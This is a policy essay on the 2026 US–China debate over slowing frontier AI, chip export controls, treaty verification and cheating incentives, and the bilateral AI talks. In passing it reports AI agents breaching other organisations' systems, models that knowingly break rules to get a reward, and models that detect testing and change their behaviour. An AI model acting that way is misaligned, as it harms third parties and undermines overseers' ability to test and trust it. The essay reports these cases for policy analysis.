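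Bauschard finds a different contradiction. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but assumes that Chinese AI will obey the state that built it. This criticism is partly unfair, because the passage Bauschard quotes begins with the risk that Chinese projects will lose control. It is stronger when applied to what Amodei says about US companies. In the same passage, he writes that they are "carefully preventing" such risks, although the incident that alarmed him happened at OpenAI and he admits that Anthropic has had similar, less severe ones.

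Bauschard also asks what a lead would consist of, since a better model doesn't produce drones without factories, minerals and engineers, and China might be ahead in some of those while the United States has the best model. He thinks an overwhelming American lead could look to Beijing like "a closing window" and tempt it to act against Taiwan. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises an earlier essay by Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look like aggression to another. For example, many Americans regard chip controls as protection, while Beijing regards them as containment.

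Some people who fear superintelligence think Amodei relies too little on China. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, says that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume, but as slowly as possible without losing. So even Lifland accepts the effect claim for a slowdown that China refuses to join, but he disagrees with Amodei about how much to risk to find out whether China will join.

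### The reaction in Washington

Trump answered on Sunday 13 September that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", and he compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the same day that Congress wouldn't lead on regulating AI safety. He accepted that AI needed guardrails, but called losing the American edge over China a "national security threat".

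The next evening, ten days before he was due to host Xi Jinping, Trump went much further on Truth Social. He wrote of a "sick conspiracy against AI and Data Centers", said that only China was happy about it, and warned "Traitors, and Leakers" to beware (Edelson, 2026, *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions*). He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

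That last remark shows that Trump objected to a slowdown he hadn't chosen, not to restraining AI companies in general. He said he already had tremendous powers over them, and his administration had forced Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. He and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about whether its lead is large enough to give some of it up for safety.

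The posts make the effect claim and hint at the influence claim. The words "conspiracy" and "traitors" suggest disloyalty, but Trump offered no evidence that China had anything to do with the essay. He had a little more evidence on data centers, since OpenAI and X had found fake Chinese accounts stirring up opposition to them.

Elliot Leavy makes a more detailed case in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (2026), published in the online magazine UnHerd. He describes two ways of winning: reaching superintelligence first, or publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks the plan threatens both. It calls for an owner who can withdraw a model if something goes wrong, which is impossible with open weights. He adds that China is already ahead in open-weight models, and that users downloaded one of them, Qwen, three billion times in six months.

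Leavy has a good point about open-weight models, because a strict duty to withdraw dangerous models would amount to a ban on publishing the most capable ones. Such a ban would hurt American developers and leave Chinese developers free to continue. His other objection is weaker, because Amodei limits the slowdown to the size of the American lead so that China doesn't reach superintelligence first. The plan could still fail if people overestimated that lead.

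Support for a slowdown came from both the American left and right. On 15 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, appeared together to urge the government to slow the AI arms race. Oliphant (2026), in *As Washington freaks out over AI, Trump declares full speed ahead*, calls this perhaps the strangest sight of the week. Barrett (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, reports that they agreed that unchecked AI is dangerous and that Washington is moving too slowly. Bannon has attacked the Chinese Communist Party for years, so it is hard to believe that he took up the cause to please it, though the slowdown he wants could still benefit China.

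### Beijing's reaction

Chinese officials and state media responded critically to Amodei's essay. Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should promote the "open and inclusive development of AI". The state newspaper *Global Times* had already published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also described the essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China", according to ABC News.

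A few days before the essay, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of American models such as Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation groundless and said the United States wanted a "monopoly of the AI industry".

Xin Qiang of Fudan University told *Global Times* that Americans feared China would catch up faster if the United States slowed down or tightened regulation, and that containing China was taking priority over safety. He also warned against using AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages". His first remark applies to Trump and Johnson, who cited competition with China as a reason for caution about regulation, and his warning applies to Amodei, who wanted rules that would preserve the American lead. Ma Jihua, a technology analyst, told the newspaper that the United States would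 not be able to constrain China's progress.

Guo and Xin objected to the way Americans talk about China and to attempts to hold it back, but neither said that China would refuse to slow down if the United States did. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system for managing AI security risks, so concern about the technology extends to senior officials. But Chinese officials often count threats to the Party's rule among those risks, and a government that wants to prevent such threats may have no interest in slowing research.

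### One proposal, two accusations

Trump and Leavy thought a slowdown would help China, while *Global Times* said Amodei wanted to hold China back. They were mostly reacting to different parts of the plan. Trump and Leavy attacked the slowdown, which would reduce the American lead if China didn't join, while the Chinese critics attacked the chip controls, which would increase it. The plan as a whole couldn't both reduce and increase the lead. If American companies slowed down by four months and tighter controls delayed Chinese developers by four months too, the lead would stay the same.

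The order of events also matters. The first two steps bind only the democracies, and Amodei says governments and companies don't have to take them all strictly in order. If Washington adopted the slowdown but later relaxed the controls, the American critics would be right. If it tightened the controls and nobody slowed down, which is closer to what Trump's critics in Beijing expect, China would be worse off without AI becoming any safer.

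Beijing's hostility is evidence against the claim of Chinese influence, at least for this proposal. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies with majority Chinese ownership, and its chief executive asked for measures that Beijing has spent years trying to end. It would be odd for Beijing to direct a campaign whose leading text called for keeping chips from Chinese companies.

Beijing's public statements may not reflect what it wants. Chinese officials who know that their praise would doom any proposal in Washington might condemn a slowdown they secretly welcomed. They might also complain loudly about the chip controls in the hope that Americans would drop that half of the plan and keep the other. Both motives are plausible, and *Global Times* publishes in English largely for foreign readers.

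Covert activity may therefore be a better guide to what Beijing wants than a press conference. The fake accounts that OpenAI found are consistent with a wish to slow American AI, but their posts did not call for limits on frontier research, and whoever ran them may not have been acting on Beijing's orders. China's treatment of its own developers would be better evidence. If Beijing wanted only the Americans to slow down, it would keep pushing its own companies forward during any joint slowdown, and verification could reveal that.

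The reply also creates a problem for the accusers. Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute cited Chinese state media articles against data centers as evidence that Beijing wanted to stop them. If hostile articles about a slowdown can be dismissed as a possible bluff, then friendly articles about a moratorium are also weak evidence of what Beijing wants. Critics who count both praise and condemnation as signs of Chinese support make the accusation impossible to disprove.

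### The same accusation against chip sales

Anthropic itself accuses people who want to sell China advanced chips of helping China. Amodei told an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 that such sales would be "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*). The comparison is exaggerated, since China already trains models that are only months behind American ones, and most AI chips are used for ordinary commercial work.

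Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, gave the full argument to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips, and to the tools for making them, the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He said China had plenty of engineers and had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, over ten times as much as the United States. He argued that China meaningfully lagged only in computing power, which American chip sales would supply.

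Chhabra asked the government to refuse sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip close in performance to the Blackwell generation, which the administration had already ruled out selling. He was even more concerned about chipmaking equipment, because a factory keeps producing chips for years. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips over the internet.

Until recently, few companies would have disputed this in public. According to Phenomenal World (2025), no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American hardware when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy in March 2025. That consensus was breaking down by October.

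Nvidia and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, argued that the controls themselves helped China. They said that without American competition, Huawei would have the Chinese market to itself and could use the revenue to improve its chips and sell them around the world. If Chinese developers could buy Nvidia's chips, they would keep writing software for them and remain dependent on an American supplier. Both sides of this dispute therefore make the effect claim, one saying that sales strengthen Chinese AI developers and the other that a ban strengthens Chinese chipmakers.

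Chhabra replied that Beijing would never allow such dependence, and that the only "addiction" it would tolerate was other countries' addiction to Chinese technology and the Chinese market. He expected China to buy American chips only until its own were good enough. He compared this to 5G telecommunications, where he thought foreign suppliers had filled China's gaps until Chinese companies could drive them out.

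Each company stands to gain from its own argument. Nvidia wants to sell chips, and chip controls hold back Anthropic's cheaper Chinese competitors. But Anthropic gave up revenue when it cut off Chinese-owned customers, which makes its concern more credible. Its argument is also stronger in the short run, because more chips would directly relieve the shortage that Chinese executives complain about. It is much harder to know whether a ban would help Huawei more in the long run.

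China did not buy the advanced chips that the administration later cleared for sale. This gave some support to Chhabra, because a government that turns down the chips won't become dependent on them. Lee explains the decision by saying that each country wants to make sure the other "cannot establish a tech chokepoint" over it. If Lee is right, Beijing has its own doubts about whether buying American chips would serve China.

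## Proposals for a treaty on superintelligence and the fear of cheating

Amodei wants American companies to slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because he doubts that China would stop too. A treaty that both countries kept would remove that limit. Opponents reply that China would sign and then cheat, and its laboratories would continue in secret while American companies stopped. This is the strongest form of the effect claim, because a treaty that China broke would end the American lead without preventing superintelligence.

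### What the proposals would forbid

On 14 September 2026, Sanders called for a treaty with China. He recalled, as he had at his April panel, that Reagan and Gorbachev negotiated on nuclear arms, and said that Trump and Xi "must do the same" to keep AI under human control, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Urges 'Great Deal Maker' Trump to Forge 'Comprehensive' AI Treaty* (2026).

The best-known result of the negotiations Sanders cites as a precedent was a 1987 treaty that banned a class of land-based missiles and let each side inspect the other's bases. The inspections worked for years, but the treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

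In *Bernie Sanders’s AI Pause Grants Big Tech Its Wildest Dreams*, Mittal, who used to work for House Speaker Mike Johnson, complains that Sanders never says which activity should stop, which could be training new models, improving old ones or letting programmers alter existing ones. Mittal thinks Sanders has borrowed the prestige of arms control without identifying AI's equivalent of a warhead.

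The bill that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September is more specific. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). David Sacks had warned about this kind of licensing when he opposed much milder rules.

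The ban is also wider than its name suggests. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some models on sale in late 2026 arguably meet that definition. According to Roll Call, the bill also bans systems with "precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans. Current models have shown some ability to deceive, so a strict regulator could order companies to withdraw products that people use every day.

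Neither the ban nor the pause depends on China. The pause would last until the American department had its rules in place, and the ban would be permanent. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence abroad, but American companies would have to stop before China had made any commitment it could break.

Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't answer the objection about China. A better defense would be Lifland's argument that pausing first would show Beijing that Washington is serious. The bill's penalties, which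 include up to 20 years in prison, would do that. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

Others who wanted an agreement with China did not call for a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House's China committee, asked for "basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wanted an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi, but thought the bill's approach should be more measured.

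The most detailed plan for checking compliance is a 16-article draft treaty by Aaron Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher (2025) explains in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that the treaty would ban training runs above a set amount of compute and monitor medium-sized ones. Countries would move their AI chips into facilities that an international agency could watch. People could keep using existing models, provided nobody had already trained a dangerous one. The treaty would also ban research into better AI methods, since developers could otherwise make progress with the chips they already had.

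Such a treaty would bind the United States only if it joined, and Scher says the plan depends on many countries taking part. For countries that refuse or break the rules, he considers measures ranging from sanctions to destroying their infrastructure. An attack on China's infrastructure is hard to imagine. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States or China would go to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, though they think either might take the risk if the other seemed about to gain a decisive advantage.

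In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a slowdown instead of a ban. Axios' *First look* describes its plan to delay superintelligence until 2040 through a deal among the major powers, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. Companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but slowly, and would reveal everything except the models' weights so that outsiders could check their work.

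| Proposal | What it would forbid | Do US limits depend on China's? | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's call for a treaty | AI that acts independently of human control | Yes, both countries would sign | Nuclear arms control is the model |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence permanently, and advanced AI development until rules exist | No | A new US department would monitor American developers |
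| Scher's draft treaty | Large training runs and research into better methods | Yes, the limits come with the treaty | An international agency would track chips and inspect sites |
| AI Futures Project plan | A fast race to superintelligence | Yes, the major powers would agree on it | Companies would disclose everything but model weights |

### Reasons to expect cheating

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to break any AI treaty, but China's record on other agreements is more mixed. In 2015, for example, Xi promised President Obama that China would not support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The promise came without any inspections, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

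The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging example. Emissions of one of these chemicals, CFC-11, began to rise again after 2012. Outside scientists used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China, without China's help. Emissions then fell sharply, apparently because the cheating had been exposed. But catching it took about six years, and a secret AI project could do a great deal in that time.

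China also accepts international inspections of its civil nuclear industry, where its own agencies work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. But as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, it chooses which facilities to open, and it doesn't open its weapons sites. Mittal fears a similar arrangement for AI, in which Beijing exempts military research. He writes that the idea could fail even without Chinese cheating, because China could also dispute American measurements or decide that a model falls just below the limit.

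Most treaty plans also depend on domestic regulators. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, would stop development of the most powerful models for 20 years. It relies on national agencies that are independent of politicians and can halt training runs, revoke licenses and dissolve companies. No Chinese regulator has that independence. If China's leaders wanted a laboratory to continue, a regulator that answers to them couldn't stop it and would be unlikely to report it.

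Chinese officials can also break rules that Beijing wants them to follow. During the 2013–2017 campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their industries by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspectors, who bypassed the local authorities. An AI company that brings jobs and prestige to a poorer province could expect similar protection. It might keep each training run below the legal limit and later combine the results into a much stronger model, while the local government helped it prepare for inspections.

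The pollution campaign also shows that Beijing can enforce rules when it wants to. The Party's committees inside many technology companies could help enforce a treaty or hide violations of it. A treaty designed for China would therefore rely less on independent regulators and more on central inspection teams, with foreign experts checking their work.

The United States and China differ mainly in what would restrain a leader who decided to cheat. An American president who ran a secret project would have to worry about courts, Congress, journalists and employees who might talk. Xi would have much less to fear from their counterparts in China. Dodge and Hochberg overstate how certain Chinese cheating is, but they are right that the United States would find it harder to cheat.

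China's incentives could change after it signs a treaty. While it needs foreign chips, other countries can punish it by withholding them. Once Chinese factories make enough good chips, China will have less to lose by leaving the treaty. This is a reason to negotiate early, whereas Aschenbrenner would wait until it is clear that America will win.

Beijing also has reasons to distrust Washington. In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Since American companies have far more compute, they could pull ahead quickly if a treaty collapsed.

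### What inspectors could detect

Mittal points out that nuclear treaties cover physical objects in known places, whereas anyone can copy, compress or modify software. Rendall and colleagues, who want the two countries to cooperate, agree that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles". Verification plans therefore focus on chips, which are expensive physical objects that use a lot of electricity.

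Large data centers are the easiest to find. Scher says that one H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws about as much power as an average home, so a site with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies also tend to announce such sites. Monitoring energy use can therefore reveal a large data center, but it is less useful for telling what the chips are doing. Scher suggests that patterns in power use might help distinguish training from other work.

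Small sites are much harder to find. The threshold in Scher's treaty is the equivalent of eight H100s, which cost $200,000 to $300,000 when he spoke in August 2025. Eight chips would use as much power as eight homes, so no electricity company would notice. Scher hopes that most owners would obey a law requiring them to register their chips, and that employees would report those who didn't. He admits that other countries would find it hard to confirm that China was enforcing such a law.

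In practice, an H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training. Eight of them would need about a century to complete 10^25 operations, the training-run size at which Anthropic's proposed rules would begin to apply. About 800 could do it in a year, using as much power as a large village. A single site with eight chips is therefore no threat, but a hundred such sites working together could be. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, 80 chips could do it in a year, which is why Scher wants to restrict research as well.

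New chips should be easier to track than existing ones. Scher estimates, in what he calls speculation, that about three factories in the world make the main component of nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record everything that leaves them. But Huawei has its chips made in China, and a Chinese government that meant to cheat would control inspectors' access to the factories. China also has many smuggled American chips, which inspectors couldn't count until Chinese companies admitted to having them.

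Inspectors who had found the chips would still need to know what they were running. Scher describes three methods, all at an early stage of research:

- Chips could report on their own work. This would give the most detail, but the government under inspection would own the chips and could use its best engineers to tamper with them.
- Inspectors could limit the connections between groups of chips. In a large training run, the groups constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas chips that answer users' questions hardly need to communicate. The method would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections.
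- Owners could hand over records of their work, and inspectors could repeat random parts of it on other machines to see if the results matched.

The third method can catch even small lies. If an owner misreported one percent of the work and inspectors repeated 300 random pieces of it, the inspectors would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. But the method works only for chips that inspectors know about.

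A ban on research would be the hardest part to check, and Scher calls it one of the weak points of the plan. A few people can develop a new training method and test it on a small number of chips. Companies don't always know what is happening on their own computers, and foreign inspectors would know much less about a laboratory than its owners do. According to Bernie Sanders's Senate office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach by its own agents that later alarmed Amodei.

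The AI Futures Project's rule of openness would help here, because outsiders could see a company's research as well as its chips. However, it could also narrow the US lead, even if nobody cheated, by showing Chinese companies how American ones build their models. The rule also wouldn't expose the work of a laboratory that no government has declared.

To find undeclared sites, Scher's treaty would rely on spies, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, in which one country asks for a check on a suspicious site in another. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar procedure. A Chinese whistleblower would take a much greater risk than an American one. Still, a larger secret project would need more chips, power and people, which would make it harder to hide. Under a treaty, countries could probably detect a project that used tens of thousands of chips, but they might miss one that used several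 hundred.

### Whether cheating would pay

Whether either country would want to cheat depends on what it expects to gain by winning the race to superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each government values winning at 100, a treaty that both sides keep at 60, and coming second at 20. If both race, each is equally likely to win. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both countries get 0.

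The first table assumes a 10 percent chance that the winner loses control. Each cell lists the value to the United States first, then the value to China.

| 10% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| US races | 90, 18 | 54, 54 |

Here the United States does better by racing, whatever China does. It gets 90 instead of 60 if China holds back, and 54 instead of 18 if China races. China is in the same position, so both race and each gets 54, although both would have preferred the treaty. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

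The second table raises the chance of losing control to 50 percent.

| 50% chance of losing control | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| US races | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

A country that cheats while the other holds back now gets only 50, so it does better by keeping the treaty. But holding back alone is still the worst result, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too. With these numbers, each country would hold back only if it was more than two-thirds sure that the other would.

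If the chance of losing control is q, each government needs confidence of 2(1 − q)/(3q) that the other will hold back. When q is 80 percent, it needs to be only one-sixth sure. When q is 40 percent or less, no amount of trust is enough, because a government does at least as well by cheating even if the other side is certain to hold back.

Inspections could make a treaty work even then. If inspectors caught the cheating early, the other country would start racing too, and in the first table the cheater would get 54 instead of 90. Cheating would not be worthwhile if inspectors caught it in time more than five times out of six. They might manage that with large data centers, but probably not with small sites or secret research. In the second table, inspections can be less reliable, because each country already wants to keep the treaty and needs only enough evidence that the other is keeping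 it too.

The United States might also reject a treaty even if it trusted China not to cheat. If it had an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, and the chance of losing control was 10 percent, it would value the race at about 76, which is more than it would get from a treaty that China kept perfectly. China would value the same race at about 32, so it would want the treaty. Someone who believes these numbers has good reason to suspect that a treaty serves China's interests, and better inspections wouldn't remove that suspicion.

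Much of the dispute is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence would be to the country that built it. Rendall and colleagues argue that the danger is serious, though they accept that the risk is uncertain. They cite AI systems that knowingly break rules to get a reward, and others that can tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behavior. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher. That figure can't be used directly in the second table, since people might still keep control of an AI that sought power.

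They give two more reasons to rate a race lower than in the first table. The United States might lose, and the race could start a war before anyone won. Each side might fear that the other was about to gain the means to destroy its nuclear forces, and a crisis over Taiwan, where factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, could escalate more easily. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China doesn't yet seem determined to pursue.

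Mittal doesn't estimate the risk of losing control, but he clearly thinks it is small. He accuses OpenAI and Anthropic of "manufacturing this panic" and thinks the main danger of a pause is that Americans would come to depend on Chinese technology, though he supports guardrails for the largest frontier models. The companies may well exaggerate the risk, but that doesn't explain the survey results, because the researchers gave their own estimates.

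People also disagree about how valuable a treaty would be if everyone kept it. ITIF (2026), a think tank for technology policy, called the Sanders–Casar bill a "profound mistake" because more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. Losing those benefits would do just as much harm if China obeyed the treaty. If that loss reduced the value of mutual restraint from 60 to 40, cheating would be the better choice even in the second table, where its value is 50.

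A treaty depends on what the two governments believe about the risk, even if they are wrong. Asharq Al-Awsat's *How China Is Preparing for the Risk of AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the risks that worry researchers at Anthropic. This suggests that Beijing doesn't dismiss those risks, but not that it would give up a chance to win the race to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to treat superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it.

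Trump's public position is close to the one in the first table. The day before Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If he is right on both points, Washington should turn down even a treaty that China is certain to keep.

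## US–China government talks on AI, May to November 2026

Three days after that speech, the White House announced that the United States and China would start a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. In April he had attacked Sanders for inviting Chinese scientists to speak about regulation, and he still insisted that the United States must stay ahead. He saw no conflict between these views and the talks, because he thought China was willing to talk only while it was behind.

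### The May summit in Beijing

The two governments had held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Later that year, Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says this was the only concrete understanding on AI the two countries had reached, and that the Geneva talks did not continue under President Trump. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), someone who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the talks found the team uninterested.

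Their attitude changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing. Less than two weeks after Sanders's panel, a senior official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication with China on AI.

On 14 May, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Lawder reported for Reuters that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said the Americans would apply "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" to AI models and then spread these to other countries, but he did not say why China would accept them. This was in effect his answer to the claim that Beijing would shape the rules, since Americans would write them.

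The two sides signed nothing on AI guardrails in Beijing, as Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. But China announced a new AI dialogue after Trump's visit, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes the result as an agreement to start a dialogue between governments. Xiao, who works at Tsinghua University, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one.

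### What the governments published in September

Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington on 23–25 September. The American side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the meeting the countries' first dialogue on AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

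After the summit, both governments published lists of results that nearly match on AI. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House announced the same two things but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, while the Chinese list has only "AI". According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the term "super intelligence".

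The US administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is not a negotiation about the superintelligence that Sanders wants to ban. Neither government committed to limiting or delaying any model. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

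Trump and Xi spoke about the talks very differently. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". The remarks don't strictly contradict each other, because Xi did not ask for any particular rule, but he seemed to want more cooperation, while Trump seemed to want none.

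### From the October proposal to Shenzhen

In an interview published on 3 October, Bessent said the United States would propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents. The governments had already announced a channel, so he was presumably referring to how it would work. *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (Stan, 2026) reports that his talks with He had covered AI agents that go rogue and the danger of non-state groups using AI in cyberattacks or biological attacks. Trump had said the week before that he did not want an AI safety deal with China.

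Bessent also said of AI executives who were asking for regulation, "Well, then they should slow down." In the same interview he said that "we cannot lose our lead to the Chinese". But if the leading American companies slowed down voluntarily, the lead would shrink as much as if a law had slowed them.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a fuller account of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (Lawder and Freifeld, 2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Bessent still did not say when the direct channel for alerts about superintelligence incidents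 would start or how the governments would handle the alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but did not describe them. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same visit Trump spoke against global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety.

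Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These rules differ, since a ship's defenses that automatically shoot down incoming missiles would break the first but perhaps not the second.

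Either rule would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the reports of the agreement are based on Bessent's account. Udinmwen (2026) noted on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

As of early December, the dialogue and the incident channel, which both governments had put in writing in September, were still the best-documented results of the AI talks. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

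### Bessent's argument from strength

In May, Bessent justified holding talks by saying that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead, and that he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead. On 23 June he told the Economic Club of New York that the Chinese were willing to talk "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead", according to *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office.

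The talks resumed after Mythos alarmed both governments and the White House changed its mind. The US lead in AI can't be the only reason they resumed, because the United States was also ahead throughout 2025, when there were no official talks.

China may also want to talk because it fears what the United States, which is ahead in AI, might build. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told ThePrint that the Chinese side was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. That worry is reasonable after the summer's incidents, in which American models broke into other organisations' systems.

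Bessent's explanation also gives some support to people who distrust the talks. If China wants guardrails because it is behind, it may hope they will slow the United States. His position is then defensible only as long as American negotiators refuse anything that would slow American companies. So far they have refused, which is his best defense against the claim that regulation has the effect of helping China. A smaller risk of the talks is that an honest warning about an American model would also reveal to Beijing what that model can do.

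His argument is meant to distinguish the administration's talks from what Sanders wanted. Whether it succeeds depends on which of Sanders's ideas he is comparing them with.

The content of the talks is close to what the April panel discussed. Xue Lan had suggested that scientists from both countries work together on safety, and an exchange of testing practices would be one way to do that. Such an exchange fits poorly with Bessent's complaint that foreigners should not tell Americans how to regulate AI, since it involves hearing about Chinese practices. Nothing in the government talks resembles the pause or the ban in the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September.

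Bessent could also say that he represented the United States, unlike a senator chairing a panel. That is a good reason for the government, not Sanders, to make agreements with Beijing. But many critics of the panel objected to the speakers' ties to the Chinese state, and by that standard the official talks are worse, because He Lifeng helps run the government that Xue and Zeng Yi advise.

Bessent's and Sanders's approaches differ less in bargaining position than Bessent suggests. Only 15 days passed between the panel and Bessent's interview in May, so the treaty negotiations Sanders wanted would have started from the same American lead. A treaty that slowed both countries equally would also preserve that lead, although a ban on superintelligence would require the leader to give up more than the follower. The Sanders–Casar bill would be an even worse bargaining tactic, because its limits don't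 depend on China accepting limits too.

Bessent's distinction therefore works against the bill, and partly against a treaty. It hardly works against the panel, which is what he attacked.

### How others judged the talks

On 25 June, after the governments had agreed to hold formal talks, two prominent China hawks spoke about AI at a Hudson Institute event on export controls. Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that "America is the superhero" and China the "supervillain". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, called AI "a moral race for our country" that it must not lose to its "biggest adversary". Neither commented on the talks in the remarks that Banks's office published.

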